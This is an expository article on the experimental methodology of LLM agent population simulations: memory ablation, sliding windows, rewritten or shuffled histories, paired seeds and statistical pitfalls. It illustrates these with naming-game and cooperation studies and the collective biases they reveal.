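# Memory and Turn-Order Manipulations as Experimental Controls in Simulated Populations of AI Agents

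## Simulated populations of AI agents and the logic of switching one part off

An agent-based simulation is a computer program in which many separate actors, or agents, make their own decisions in a shared environment. Researchers build such programs to find out how a group's behaviour can arise from its members' individual actions. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023) divides a simulation into the agents, their environment and the interactions that link them. The classic example is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing segregation. Each simulated household moves away when too few of its neighbours belong to its own group, and these moves can turn a mixed neighbourhood into a segregated one, although the program contains no instruction to segregate.

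Schelling's households followed a fixed rule. In other simulations, the agents are learning algorithms that adjust their choices by trial and error. In many recent ones, a large language model makes each agent's decisions. It receives a description of the agent's situation in ordinary text and replies in text. Researchers then record a collective outcome, a number that describes the whole population, such as the share of agents that cooperate or the number of competing words still in use.

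One way to look for an explanation of that number is to rerun the simulation with a single part changed. What each agent can see of the past and the order in which the agents act suit this especially well, because with language-model agents both are set in the surrounding software, outside the model.

### One cycle of a simulation

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) describes a simple simulation in which two agents each name a letter. If the letters match, both gain 100 points, and if they differ, both lose 50. The standard population had 24 agents, all copies of one language model, choosing from ten letters.

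A cycle begins with the scheduler, the part of the program that decides when each agent acts and what it has seen by then. In the letter game, the scheduler draws two agents at random, and neither sees the other's letter before choosing. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes Concordia, a Google DeepMind software library that supports other schedules. In one of its engines, all agents act within the same time step, as traders do when they submit their orders together. In another, they take turns, as speakers do in a conversation. Concordia can also let agents act at any time, as people do on social media.

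Next the program writes a prompt, the text the model will read. In the letter game, the prompt contains the rules, the available letters, a record of the agent's latest interactions, the round number and the agent's score. Each line of the record gives the agent's letter, its partner's letter and the resulting points. The record starts empty and normally holds at most five interactions, a limit called the memory window. The model replies with a letter and a reason, in a fixed format that lets the program extract the letter.

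The program then compares the two letters, updates both scores and adds a line to each agent's record, dropping the oldest line once the record is full. The scheduler draws another pair and the cycle repeats. A run is one complete simulation, from the empty records to the last interaction. By the fifteenth population-wide round, three of the four models that Ashery and colleagues tested had reached a single shared letter.

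### A memory made of text

The model does not need memory for this cycle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a function, f(p) → a, that takes a prompt p and returns an answer a. Answering does not change the model's parameters, the numbers set in training, so the next answer depends only on the next prompt. Any continuity an agent has comes from the code around the model, which van Duijn and colleagues call the harness.

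Commercial models work this way too. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, the interface to its Claude models is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. The developer can also insert earlier replies that the model never wrote. OpenAI's *Conversation state* likewise describes each request as independent and stateless.

An experimenter can remove an agent's memory by leaving lines out of the prompt, which is called memory ablation, or give the agent a false past by writing different lines. Both methods leave the model and its instructions unchanged. Nobody can do this to a human volunteer, and it is harder with a learning algorithm because past experience has changed the algorithm's parameters.

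The removal is complete only if the experimenter finds every other place where the past survives. In the letter game, the prompt contains the running score as well as the record. If only the record is deleted, an agent that reads a score of −50 in round 2 can still work out that its first attempt failed. The past may also survive on the provider's servers. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer ways to store a conversation so that the developer need not resend it, but the stored text still reaches the model, and OpenAI bills all the earlier tokens (word fragments) in such a chain as input. These tokens also count towards the context window, the maximum number of tokens a single request can use, which limits how much of the past any prompt can hold.

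Training leaves a model with biases that no edit to the prompt removes. For example, it may favour one letter over another before the first round.

### One pattern, several possible causes

That possibility matters because agreement in the letter game can arise in more than one way. When Ashery and colleagues let the agents choose from the whole alphabet, the population consistently settled on A. Individual agents overwhelmingly preferred A from the first move, before they had any history, so they would have agreed without influencing one another. With a pool of ten letters that did not include A, agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 2 showed no detectable preference at the first move, but their populations still agreed. Someone who saw only the final state, with every agent naming the same letter, could not tell these cases apart.

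The problem is older than language models. In the 1990s Joshua Epstein proposed that to explain a social pattern is to "grow" it from simple local rules. *Agent-based Computational Economics in Management Accounting Research* (2020) repeats a warning from Epstein, later echoed by the sociologists Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, that other models may generate the same pattern. Generating a pattern therefore shows that a set of rules is sufficient to produce it, but not whether those rules were at work in the case the researcher wanted to explain.

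This is easy to demonstrate with language-model agents because a rule can be one sentence in the prompt. In *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) simulated a residential block in which white households left at a higher rate than Black ones, by 2.4 percentage points per half-year. They then added one sentence at a time to every household's description. Each of four sentences widened the gap, to between 4.5 and 6.8 points. One described a dislike of living among neighbours of another group, and another described an expectation that similar neighbours would soon leave. Any of the four could therefore explain a wide gap.

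### Measuring what a change does

The remedy is a comparison. The researcher runs the unaltered simulation, or baseline, and an altered version that differs from it in one part, and measures the same collective outcome Y in both. With M pairs of runs, the estimated effect of the alteration is the average difference:

$$\widehat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left(Y_m^{\text{altered}} - Y_m^{\text{baseline}}\right)$$

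A single pair of runs is not enough because chance affects many parts of a simulation, including how agents are paired and which words the model chooses. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) criticises earlier work for relying on single runs. Its own simulation of a technology forum ran 30 times with identical settings but a different random seed each time. A random seed is a number that determines the sequence a program's random-number generator produces.

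Seeds can also make the comparison sharper. If the baseline and the altered version start from the same seed, both may get the same lucky and unlucky draws, which then cancel out in the difference. Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, give the algebra: the variance of the estimated effect is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\mathrm{Var}(Y^{\text{altered}}) + \mathrm{Var}(Y^{\text{baseline}}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(Y^{\text{altered}}, Y^{\text{baseline}})\right)$$

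so the more closely the paired outcomes move together, the fewer runs the researcher needs.

A shared seed, however, fixes the sequence of random numbers but not what the program uses each number for. *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024) explains that two versions of a simulation stop matching at the first random number that one uses and the other does not. In that paper, Buffalo and colleagues give the example of a placebo vaccine in a simulated epidemic. The placebo protects nobody, but the program still draws a number to check whether it worked, so every later event gets a different number from the one it had in the baseline. Randomising the turn order can cause the same problem, because the program must draw an order that the fixed-order version never needed. Buffalo and colleagues solve this by computing each random number from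 the seed and a label for the event, such as "agent 3 meets agent 7 in round 12", so that the same event always gets the same number.

With language models, even that gives only partial control. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports repeated coding tests at temperature zero, the setting that in theory makes a model's output fully predictable. Over ten repeats, the success rate of one model, Qwen3-32B, still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% because of details such as rounding and how servers batch requests. Researchers can estimate the average effect without perfect pairing if they average enough independent runs of each version. Poor pairing increases the number of runs they need and makes the difference within any one pair weak evidence of what the alteration did in that run.

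Researchers can easily miscount the independent observations in a simulation. A simulation with 100 agents and 50 rounds yields 5,000 decisions, but if they all come from one run, they share one history. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) compares this to tracking a million data packets through a single simulated network, which measures one experiment a million times. Treating such measurements as independent is called pseudoreplication. Researchers can avoid it by reducing each run to one number and calculating the uncertainty across runs. *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026) follows this practice, averaging the three test episodes that share a seed before it computes any uncertainty, which leaves ten numbers instead of thirty.

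Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, tested whether copies of one model stop being independent once they interact. Eight copies discussed a budget for 30 rounds and answered a short, unrelated personality questionnaire before and after. Summed over five traits, their answers shifted about 0.92 points more than those of copies that had the same briefings but no discussion. Copies that only wrote notes to themselves for 30 rounds showed roughly three-quarters of that shift, so part of it does not require a partner. Treating the eight agents as independent despite their shared history overstated the effective sample size by a factor of up to 1.91.

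When each run counts as one observation, a few runs can provide only weak evidence. Zheng and colleagues point out that three altered runs and three baseline runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if every altered run scores below every baseline run, a two-sided test of how often chance would produce such a clean split cannot give a p-value below 2/20, or 0.10.

### Four agents and two words

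A game smaller than the letter game shows the whole procedure. Four agents, copies of one model, choose between two invented words, "bim" and "tok", for 20 rounds. In each round the program pairs them at random, and both partners choose before either sees the other's word. The collective outcome Y is the share of the four agents that pick the more popular word in the last round, so it can be 0.5, 0.75 or 1. In the baseline, an agent about to play round 3 might receive this prompt:

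```
You and a partner each pick one word: bim or tok.
If the words match, you each gain 1 point.
If they differ, you each gain 0 points.
Try to gain as many points as you can.
```

Your past rounds:
You picked bim, your partner picked tok: 0 points.
You picked tok, your partner picked tok: 1 point.

Reply with one word.
```

In the altered version the agent receives this in every round:

```
You and a partner each pick one word: bim or tok.
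If the words match, you each gain 1 point.
If they differ, you each gain 0 points.
Try to gain as many points as you can.
```

Reply with one word.
```

Neither prompt includes a round number or a running score, which could reveal information about earlier rounds. The program also shuffles the order of the two words at each call, as Ashery and colleagues did with their letters, so that a habit of picking the first item on a list is not mistaken for agreement.

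Chance alone produces some agreement. If each agent chooses by coin toss, there are 16 equally likely results: all four agree in 2 of them, three agree in 8, and the group splits evenly in 6. The average of Y is (2 × 1 + 8 × 0.75 + 6 × 0.5) / 16, or about 0.69. Suppose the baseline, with its record of past rounds, averages 0.98 over 30 runs.

If Y drops to 0.69 without the record, the effect is −0.29 and the agents are doing no better than coin flips. This rules out a strong preference for one word shared by all four copies as the explanation, since it would have kept them in agreement. The record could still have worked in several ways. The agents may have copied their last partner, repeated whichever word last won a point, or echoed the word that appeared most often in the prompt. Deleting the record also shortened the prompt and removed the only sign that the game has more than one round,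 and either change could affect the model's answer.

Now suppose that Y stays at 0.98. Then the record was not necessary for agreement in this set-up, and the leading explanation is a common preference. Agents that each pick "bim" 98 times in 100, without any information about one another, produce an average Y of 0.98. A leak that the experimenter overlooked, such as a conversation stored on the provider's servers, would give the same result. The record might still create agreement in a model with no initial preference.

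A fall in agreement to 0.85 is harder to interpret. A milder preference, with each agent picking "bim" about 84 times in 100, would explain the remaining agreement, and memory would then have raised it from 0.85 to 0.98. That 0.13 increase is not a general measure of memory's contribution, because with a weaker preference agreement would have started lower and the same memory might still have raised it to 0.98.

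The experimenter can narrow the possible explanations by looking at the first round, when even the baseline agents have no history to read. If nearly all of them open with "bim", the preference was there from the start. In some of their tests, Ashery and colleagues also generated random six-character strings until they found sets among which the model, with no memory, had almost no preference.

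## Ways to remove or alter an agent's memory

The bluntest way to alter an agent's memory is to delete the record of past rounds, as in the four-agent game. An experimenter can also shorten the record, falsify it, shuffle it, give some agents more of it than others, or bring in a record from another simulation. These interventions hold different things constant, so they test different explanations.

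| Intervention | What changes | What stays the same | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | The agent sees none of its past interactions | Model, rules and schedule | Whether the outcome needs any record of the past |
| Sliding window | The number of past interactions shown, H | The format and truth of each record | How far back the relevant history goes |
| Rewritten history | The content of the records | Their number and format | Whether agents respond to what the records describe or only to the amount of text |
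| Shuffled history | The partner or the moment attached to each record | The records themselves | Whether it matters who did something, or when |
| Unequal windows | H differs between agents in one run | The model and the rounds the agents play together | Whether the agents with long memories drive the outcome |
| Carried-over memory | The agent arrives with records from another environment | Model and new task | Whether experience in one setting alters behaviour in another |

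### Removing the whole record

*The Energy Society* (2026) describes a simulation in which agents take jobs to earn the energy they need to stay active. In one experiment, the prompts omitted all information about earlier rounds, including the agent's own results and those of other agents. The agents moved towards harder jobs, which pay more but fail more often, and their outcomes varied more. One agent that had always run out of energy in the baseline survived an entire run. But job collisions hardly changed, probably because the agents still talked in each round before choosing jobs.

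Experimenters can also add memory to agents that normally have none. *DPBench* (2026) tests whether agents that need the same resources end in deadlock. Groups of five agents deadlocked in 90% of 30 runs without memory, 85% of 20 runs with a memory window of three time steps, and 90% of 20 runs with a window of five. With so few runs, the 95% interval for the three-step window is 64% to 95%, so a moderate benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

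*Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) describes an early memory ablation with language-model agents, which measured how believable individual characters' answers were rather than a collective outcome. The researchers built a village of 25 characters whose memories held observations, plans and "reflections", which are conclusions the model draws from earlier memories. After two simulated days, they interviewed the characters. The model answered each question with the character's full memory, without reflections, without reflections or plans, and with no memory. Crowdworkers who had studied the character's life wrote a fifth set of answers. One hundred people then ranked the answers by believability.

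Agents with full memory ranked first, with a rating of 29.89 on a scale derived from the rankings. The rating fell to 26.88 without reflections, 25.64 without reflections or plans, and 21.21 with no memory, which was slightly below the crowdworkers' 22.95. One character, Abigail, denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv when the model had no access to her observations.

All these answers drew on the same two days, which the characters had lived through with their full memories. Park and colleagues never ran the village with ablated agents, because the simulations would have drifted into different states and become hard to compare. They measured collective outcomes, such as news of a Valentine's Day party spreading from one character to 13, only with full memory. The ablation is therefore evidence about how believable individual characters sound in an interview, but not about what a village without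 reflections would have done. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a later survey (Du, 2026), reports that agents without reflections fell into repetitive behaviour within 48 simulated hours, but the original experiment contains no such simulation.

Park and colleagues expected their design to understate the effect of memory, since ablated agents would have had different experiences. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) helps check this kind of expectation by comparing single agents in live psychological tasks with agents that received a fixed, prerecorded history whatever they chose. In one task, the agent's options differed between the two versions in two-thirds of rounds. Memory improved the agents' scores by 0.389 nats (a unit of information) on the fixed histories and by 0.265 in live interaction. The fixed histories may therefore have overstated the effect of memory, but the uncertainty is too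 large to tell whether they overstated or understated it.

### Shortening it

The record in the letter game is a sliding window of the latest H interactions. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) varied H in a similar game, with 16 agents that could meet only their neighbours on a network. Their program adds an entry to the record after every interaction and deletes the oldest entry if there are then more than H.

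With H = 2, an agent sees only its last two interactions. If its first three partners chose M, P and J, in that order, it sees only the interactions where partners chose P and J when it makes its fourth choice.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert compared memory windows of 2, 5 and 10 and excluded both zero and unlimited memory. An agent with no memory would show only how the model responds to the bare prompt, which they checked separately with 2,000 prompts that contained no history. With unlimited memory, an agent would never forget its first interactions, and the amount it remembered would depend on how long the run lasted.

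The queue also allows a check for errors that needs no extra runs. Windows of 2 and 10 interactions produce the same prompt from the same history until an agent has had more than two interactions. If the two versions differ before then, the cause must be chance or a mistake in the program.

Testing several memory windows can reveal more than comparing memory with no memory. In *The Memory Curse*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine window lengths, from 0 to 80 rounds, in cooperation games between two or three agents. In many settings, cooperation peaked at a short window, a peak that a comparison of only 0 and 80 rounds would have missed.

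Du also describes memories that can't simply be cut off at one end, such as rolling summaries, which condense older history into a shorter text, and stores from which the program retrieves only selected records. The village characters had such a store. The program scored each memory by how recent, important and relevant it was and put the highest-scoring ones in the prompt. If an agent keeps a summary alongside its window, an event that has left the window can still influence the agent through the summary.

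### Rewriting and shuffling it

Shortening an agent's memory window changes both what it knows and how much text it reads. Memory sanitisation separates the two. Liu and colleagues kept an 80-round history but replaced all except the latest X rounds with invented records in which both players cooperated. With X = 2, this made 78 of the 80 records false. Cooperation recovered substantially, so the length of the history alone could not explain its collapse. But false records of cooperation are themselves a strong signal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents responded to losing the bad records or to gaining good ones.

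Replacing an agent's earlier messages with neutral filler can help separate the effect of their content from the effect of their length. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, using single assistants that received a task piece by piece over several messages. They replaced the assistant's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged", either once or repeated to match the original reply's length, and had the model write its final answer again. In 264 conversations, the short version raised the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the length-matched version by 0.068, so the content of the old replies, rather than their length, had evidently lowered the scores. However, the user's messages were prerecorded, so the user could not react to the altered assistant as other agents in a population would.

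Shuffling keeps the true records but changes their order. Suppose an experimenter shuffles the lines of an agent's record in the game of "bim" and "tok". Each word still appears the same number of times, so an agent that picks the most frequent word should behave as before. An agent that copies its latest partner will often choose differently. Shuffling can therefore distinguish between these two explanations of the agent's behavior, which deleting the record does not do.

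*Peer Memory Changes Who LLM Agents Consult* (Chu, Joseph and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which six agents answered questions and could consult one another, but only two held useful evidence. The program kept statistics on how well each agent did after consulting each peer, and used them to choose whom that agent should consult next. For a second set of questions, the agents started with no statistics, the correct ones, or statistics attached to the wrong peers.

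On the model Qwen3-32B, correct memory reduced regret (how far the choices fell short of the best available colleague) by 7.4% compared with no memory, while shuffled memory reduced it by practically nothing. Past experience therefore helped only when it was matched to the right agent. The result was less clear on a second model, Gemma-4-31B-it, and correct memory produced no detectable gain in the accuracy of the final answers on either model. The shuffle was also incomplete. About a third of the records on the two well-informed agents were still assigned to one of those two, which may have hidden part of the difference between correct and shuffled memory.

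Changing the order of records can also change which ones an agent keeps, if its memory system discards records as they arrive. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *RoutePrism*, fed a single assistant's memory the same dated records forwards and backwards. One system grouped similar records and kept the last arrival in each group, so the reversal left it with almost entirely different records. On questions where the reversal had removed the one record that supported the right answer, accuracy was 21% without that record and 88% once the researchers restored it. Adding an irrelevant record from the same pool instead, in a prompt of equal length, gave only 28%. An experimenter who shuffles the input to such a system may therefore delete information unintentionally.

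### Unequal and borrowed memories

When every agent in a population gets a longer memory and the population's behaviour changes, it is hard to tell which agents started the change. Liu and colleagues mixed agents with a memory window of 2 rounds and agents with a window of 80 in the same game. The agents came from the same model and played the same rounds together, so a difference in their behaviour points to the window as the cause. The long-memory agents cooperated less. But the short-memory agents were responding to the long-memory agents, so their behaviour does not isolate the effect of short memory. To measure that effect, the researchers also needed games in which every agent had the short window.

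An agent's memory can also come from another simulation. *Shachi* (Kuroki, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents a software framework that divides an agent into a language model, a configuration that describes its identity, a memory and a set of tools. Because these parts are separate, an agent can move from one simulation to another with its memory intact. The researchers gave a test of cognitive biases to agents from OASIS, a simulated social network, and EconAgent, a simulated economy, and compared their results with those of agents that started with a fresh memory.

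The two histories shifted the answers in different ways. After the social network, the largest changes included a stronger preference for immediate rewards and more bias towards one's own group. After the economy, agents valued what they already owned more highly and became less averse to losses. Any long, irrelevant text might alter a model's answers, but it would not obviously produce two such different patterns. Kuroki and colleagues ran the comparison only three times and had no control with neutral memories of equal length, so their explanations of the individual shifts remain guesses.

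The framework also lets researchers plant a memory of something the agent never experienced. In a simulated stock market, agents that had read a headline about coming tariffs submitted 0.51 buy orders for every sell order in one stock. The ratio was 0.62 for agents that saw the same headline but also had in memory a summary of research describing how tariffs had depressed share prices. The summary made agents less inclined to sell, even though it described falling prices.

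Swapping whole agents between tasks is a rougher test of memory's effect, because the agents can differ in more than memory. In an auction, an agent that consisted only of a language model scored 38% lower than the agent designed for the auction, which had both a memory and a configuration. An agent with a memory but no configuration scored only 8% lower, so memory probably accounted for most of the gap.

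### What survives the deletion

The running score can reveal a deleted record, and it also includes points from rounds that a sliding window has dropped. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's sample prompt lists one match and two failures, which add up to zero points, and then gives the agent's score as 500. At 100 points a match, the agent must have had at least five earlier matches that it can no longer see. The score does not show which letters were involved, but it suggests that coordination has gone well. Summary statistics that some designs add to the history, such as the cooperation rates and cumulative payoffs in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), create the same problem.

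An agent that keeps notes still has some memory after its conversation is cleared. In *RevengeBench* (2026), agents run experiments to work out the hidden program that controls a player in a game. GPT-5 closed 67.2% of the initial gap between its reconstruction and the real player when the researchers cleared the conversation after every round, and 71.9% when it kept the conversation. The loss is small, but the agents still had their own summaries of earlier rounds, so the difference measures what the full conversation adds to those summaries. It is weak evidence of how an agent without any memory would perform.

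Besides a preference for certain letters, training leaves the model with facts that can be mistaken for an agent's own memories. In *Generative Agents*, a character called Yuriko described her neighbour Adam Smith as the author of *Wealth of Nations*. Nothing in the simulated village linked him to the book; the model had learned about the 18th-century economist of the same name in training.

### Memory outside the agent

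Information about the past can also persist in the agents' shared environment. Termites coordinate their building this way, each responding to what others have already built, in a process biologists call stigmergy. *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) describes a simulation in which almost all memory is of this kind. Three agents act in cycles. At the start of each cycle, an agent receives a general instruction to explore and play, the cycle number and a request to continue its work. It has no memory of its earlier cycles, but it can send messages and write to a text store that all three agents share.

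The stored text and the messages decay. The probability that the program corrupts a letter or digit depends on the text's age *a* in cycles, along an S-shaped curve with its midpoint at 10 and a slope of 0.5:

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-0.5(a-10)}}$$

The program deletes the text once this probability passes 0.95, at an age of about 16 cycles. If its content lasts longer, an agent must have read it, or something derived from it, and written it down again, unless the model generated the same content twice independently.

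Jones and Hauert ran the system ten times for 100 cycles, with two combinations of Claude, Kimi and Gemini models. They looked for invented names and phrases that appeared at least ten times over at least 20 cycles, with no gap longer than ten cycles. To reduce the influence of training, they excluded terms that appeared in more than one run, since a model might produce those in any run. Many terms remained, such as "Ghost-Orchard", so the agents had kept a shared vocabulary that none of them could remember using. Some names lasted for almost an entire run.

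In some runs, the agents kept adding to a few large documents. In others, they wrote new summaries every cycle under labels such as "cycle_47_summary", which were easy to find again because the prompt included the cycle number. In two runs, the agents relied heavily on the labels themselves. The program corrupted only the text beneath the labels, so a list of descriptive labels worked as a second, more reliable memory.

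The study has no control condition without the shared store or without text decay. Jones and Hauert acknowledge that they cannot attribute the agents' behaviour to decay, and the study is small, with only ten runs and two combinations of models. It does show that clearing each agent's prompt may not be enough for a memory ablation. Clearing prompts after every cycle would count as complete removal in the letter game, but this population still had a memory going back dozens of cycles.

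### A shorter prompt and an invented past

Ablation can also change behaviour for reasons that have little to do with the lost information, most obviously because it shortens the input. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) tested five models on mathematics, question answering and coding. Their performance fell by between 13.9% and 85% as the input grew, even when they could retrieve every relevant fact. It still fell when the added text was only blank space, or when the researchers masked the text so that the models could not attend to it. These results suggest that deleting a long history could improve an agent's decisions whatever the history contained.

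*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) disputes the explanation. In a retrieval test with 32,000 tokens, visible neutral filler did not reduce the model's accuracy, but masking the same filler lowered it by 46 percentage points. Masking leaves long gaps between the positions of the remaining words, and such gaps do not occur in training. On a multiple-choice test, a small model scored 59.1% without filler, 57.5% with about 4,000 tokens of neutral text and 36.0% with the same amount of blank space. About 2,000 tokens of blank space did not cause a similar drop.

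An experimenter who wants to keep the prompt's length constant should therefore pad it with ordinary neutral text. How much this matters depends on the simulation. Ten lines of the letter game's record take perhaps 200 tokens, far below the lengths in these tests, while 80 rounds of a game with several players can take thousands. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert decline to control for length and call it "part of the treatment". That is reasonable for an engineer deciding how much memory to give an agent, because a longer memory always means a longer prompt, but it is less satisfactory for a researcher who wants to know whether the agents learned from the past.

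A model may also guess at a missing history. Jones and Hauert's agents had to "continue" work they knew nothing about. The Claude and Kimi agents sometimes tried to open documents before checking which ones existed, guessing at labels such as "current_project" and "current_task". Gemini guessed less often and more fancifully, with labels such as "dream_log". When Abigail denied knowing Rajiv, the model did the opposite and took the missing record to mean that nothing had happened. In either case, the agent acts on an assumed past whose contents the experimenter no longer controls. Other unstated details create the same causal problem.

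The wording of the remaining prompt can encourage such guesses. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert instruct the agent to analyse the interaction history in its prompt. An agent with no memory would read this instruction every round and find no history. Deleting the instruction as well would fix this, but then the two versions would differ in more than memory.

Software errors can distort tests of memory. Son, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Inference*, found several in their own question-answering system, whose agents could draw on stored reasoning from earlier questions. In all the early ablations, the system never read the stored text, so the researchers had compared two versions without memory. In one later test, memory seemed to raise accuracy by 37 percentage points, but the program had extracted answers differently in the two versions, and the gain shrank to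 one point once the researchers corrected this. A repeated run could also retrieve its own answers from the previous attempt, because the store had not been emptied.

Son and colleagues recommend counting how often the program uses the memory and comparing the complete requests that the two versions send to the model. The requests should differ only in the part under test. In a simulated population, two runs soon develop different histories, so their prompts will differ in other parts even when the manipulation works correctly. The experimenter can avoid this problem by saving one agent's history and generating both prompts from it.

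## How memory shapes the conventions a population settles on

The letter game is a naming game, a type of simulation that dates back to Luc Steels's 1995 work on how a group can agree on words without a leader. Such a shared word is a convention, meaning that agents use it because others do and a different word would have worked equally well. Each agent meets one partner at a time and never sees the whole group, so a word can spread only if agents remember what earlier partners chose. It is less obvious whether memory also determines which word the group adopts, and whether a longer memory helps or hinders agreement.

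### The game before language models

In the standard version, which involves no language model, every agent keeps a list of words that is empty at the start. One step goes as follows:

1. The program picks two agents at random and makes one the speaker and the other the hearer.
2. The speaker says a word from its list, chosen at random, or invents one if the list is empty.
3. If the hearer already has the word, both agents delete every other word from their lists.
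4. If the hearer does not have the word, it adds the word to its list.

The agents first invent many words, then their lists grow as the words spread, and finally they delete all but a single word. Dall'Asta, Baronchelli and colleagues found in *Non-equilibrium dynamics of language games on complex networks* that agents who could meet only their neighbours on a network still always reached consensus, except on some networks made up of close-knit communities, where several words could coexist for a long time.

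Researchers limited memory in naming games well before language models were used as agents. In *The Naming Game in Social Networks* (2010), a hearer whose word list was full dropped its oldest word to make room for a new one. According to the paper, this limit can slow consensus.

In the letter game, each language-model agent has a record of recent meetings instead of a list of words. A match deletes nothing from this record, so an old failure stays there until newer entries push it out. The program also no longer contains a rule for turning memory into a choice. Ashery and colleagues prompted the model to examine the history but didn't specify how to use it, so researchers have to infer the model's own rule from its choices.

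### First choices with an empty memory

In the standard game, populations settled on some of the ten letters far more often than others, whereas interchangeable letters would each have been chosen in about one run in ten. The favourites varied between models. A model might have preferred certain letters from the start, or the preference might have developed as the agents reacted to one another.

To separate these possibilities, Ashery and colleagues collected thousands of choices that each model made with an empty record and tested whether the letters came up equally often. Only the two Llama 3 models clearly favoured some of the ten letters from the start, yet populations of all four models came to favour some letters over others.

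The comparison is easier to follow with only two letters, Q and M. None of the four models showed a statistically significant preference on its first choice:

| Model | First choices that were M | Runs that ended in agreement on M |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48.7% of 5,000 | 40 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50.8% of 10,000 | 40 of 40 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% of 10,000 | 26 of 40 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1% of 10,000 | 36 of 40 |

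Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias, meaning that the population favours one name although single agents with no history do not. The evidence is strongest for Llama 3, whose first choices leaned slightly towards Q, so a small initial preference for M that the test failed to detect cannot explain why M won every run. The evidence is weak for Claude, since 40 tosses of a fair coin would split 26 to 14 or more unevenly about 8% of the time.

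### Histories that mirror each other

To find out where the preference came from, Ashery and colleagues followed Llama 3.1 agents through their first three meetings. After one meeting, an agent almost always repeated its letter if it had matched its partner's and switched to its partner's letter if it had not. Averaged over the four possible records of that meeting, the agents chose M 48.7% of the time, so they still showed no detectable preference.

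By the third meeting, the model no longer treated the letters Q and M alike. The researchers measured its choices for the eight most likely two-meeting histories, which form four pairs. Swapping Q and M in one history of a pair produces the other, so an unbiased model would respond to both in the same way, with the letters swapped. In the table below, X is the letter that the agent's latest partner chose, and Y is the other one.

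| The agent's first two meetings | Chance of choosing X if X is M | Chance of choosing X if X is Q |
|---|---|---|
| Chose X and met Y, then chose Y and met X | 0.848 | 0.451 |
| Chose Y and met X, then matched on X | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| Matched on Y, then chose Y and met X | 0.936 | 0.841 |
| Matched on X twice | 0.999 | 0.989 |

M has the advantage in every row, by far the largest in the top row. An agent in that row chose M while its partner chose Q, so it switched to Q, but its next partner chose M. It then returns to M 84.8% of the time. An agent with the mirror-image history returns to Q only 45.1% of the time and otherwise stays with M. Each letter appears equally often in the two histories, but agents with these histories choose M about 70% of the time on average.

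Averaged over all eight histories, the probability of choosing M is 56.3%. If two agents at this stage meet and choose independently, they match on M with a probability of 0.563², or about 0.32, and on Q with a probability of 0.437², or about 0.19. Agents who have just matched nearly always repeat the letter, so more agents keep using M and M's small lead grows. Their next partners encounter M more often and add it to their records, until eventually no record contains Q. Ashery and colleagues consider 56.3% a conservative figure because some agents will meet partners with more experience, who favour M more strongly.

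Agents can also favour an option early on that the population doesn't settle on. In their second meeting, Llama 3.1 agents leaned slightly towards Q, if anything, but the population settled on M.

The researchers also started populations with every agent's memory full of successful matches on one letter. Most models kept to that letter indefinitely, but Llama 3.1 agents abandoned Q for M even when they remembered only successes with Q. When they started with M instead, the convention held until 10 of the 24 agents always chose Q.

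The probabilities in the table describe how one model responds to one prompt, so an experimenter could measure them by showing a single agent invented histories. The bias therefore does not exist only in the group, although the term "collective bias" can suggest that it does. Interaction supplies histories that reveal a preference hidden when the prompt is empty, so single-agent tests would miss this preference if they used only an empty memory.

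Ashery and colleagues repeated the measurement on a version of Llama 3.1 that had not yet been fine-tuned to follow instructions, using two random six-character strings as the names. With an empty record, the model chose one of the strings 50.6% of the time. After one meeting, it chose that string 63.0% of the time on average, and more than half the time for each of the four possible records. Even agents that had just matched on the other string chose this one 53.4% of the time. Such a bias therefore does not require fine-tuning. In this model, much of the change appeared to come from having any history at all, rather than from what the history contained.

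Critics have argued that the models may have learned the game from their training data. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) responds that the bias builds up with memory and differs between models.

### Longer memories on a network

Ashery and colleagues found that agreement also emerged with other memory windows, but they did not focus on the window's effect. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert studied that effect with 16 agents, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. The agents chose from ten letters and played on eight networks with memory windows of 2, 5 or 10 meetings. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran each combination of network and memory window 18 times, for 432 runs. Each run had 1,600 meetings, or about 200 per agent.

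Every agent had three neighbours, so none was a hub, even in the four networks the researchers call centralised. Those networks had clusters, in which an agent's neighbours were often neighbours of each other, and a few agents connected the clusters. The four decentralised networks had less clustering, and any two agents were only a few links apart.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert measured how long each run took to settle by counting the distinct letters in use. They considered a run settled once this count stayed no more than 0.5 above its final level for the rest of the run. They also recorded how often partners matched in the last 50 rounds.

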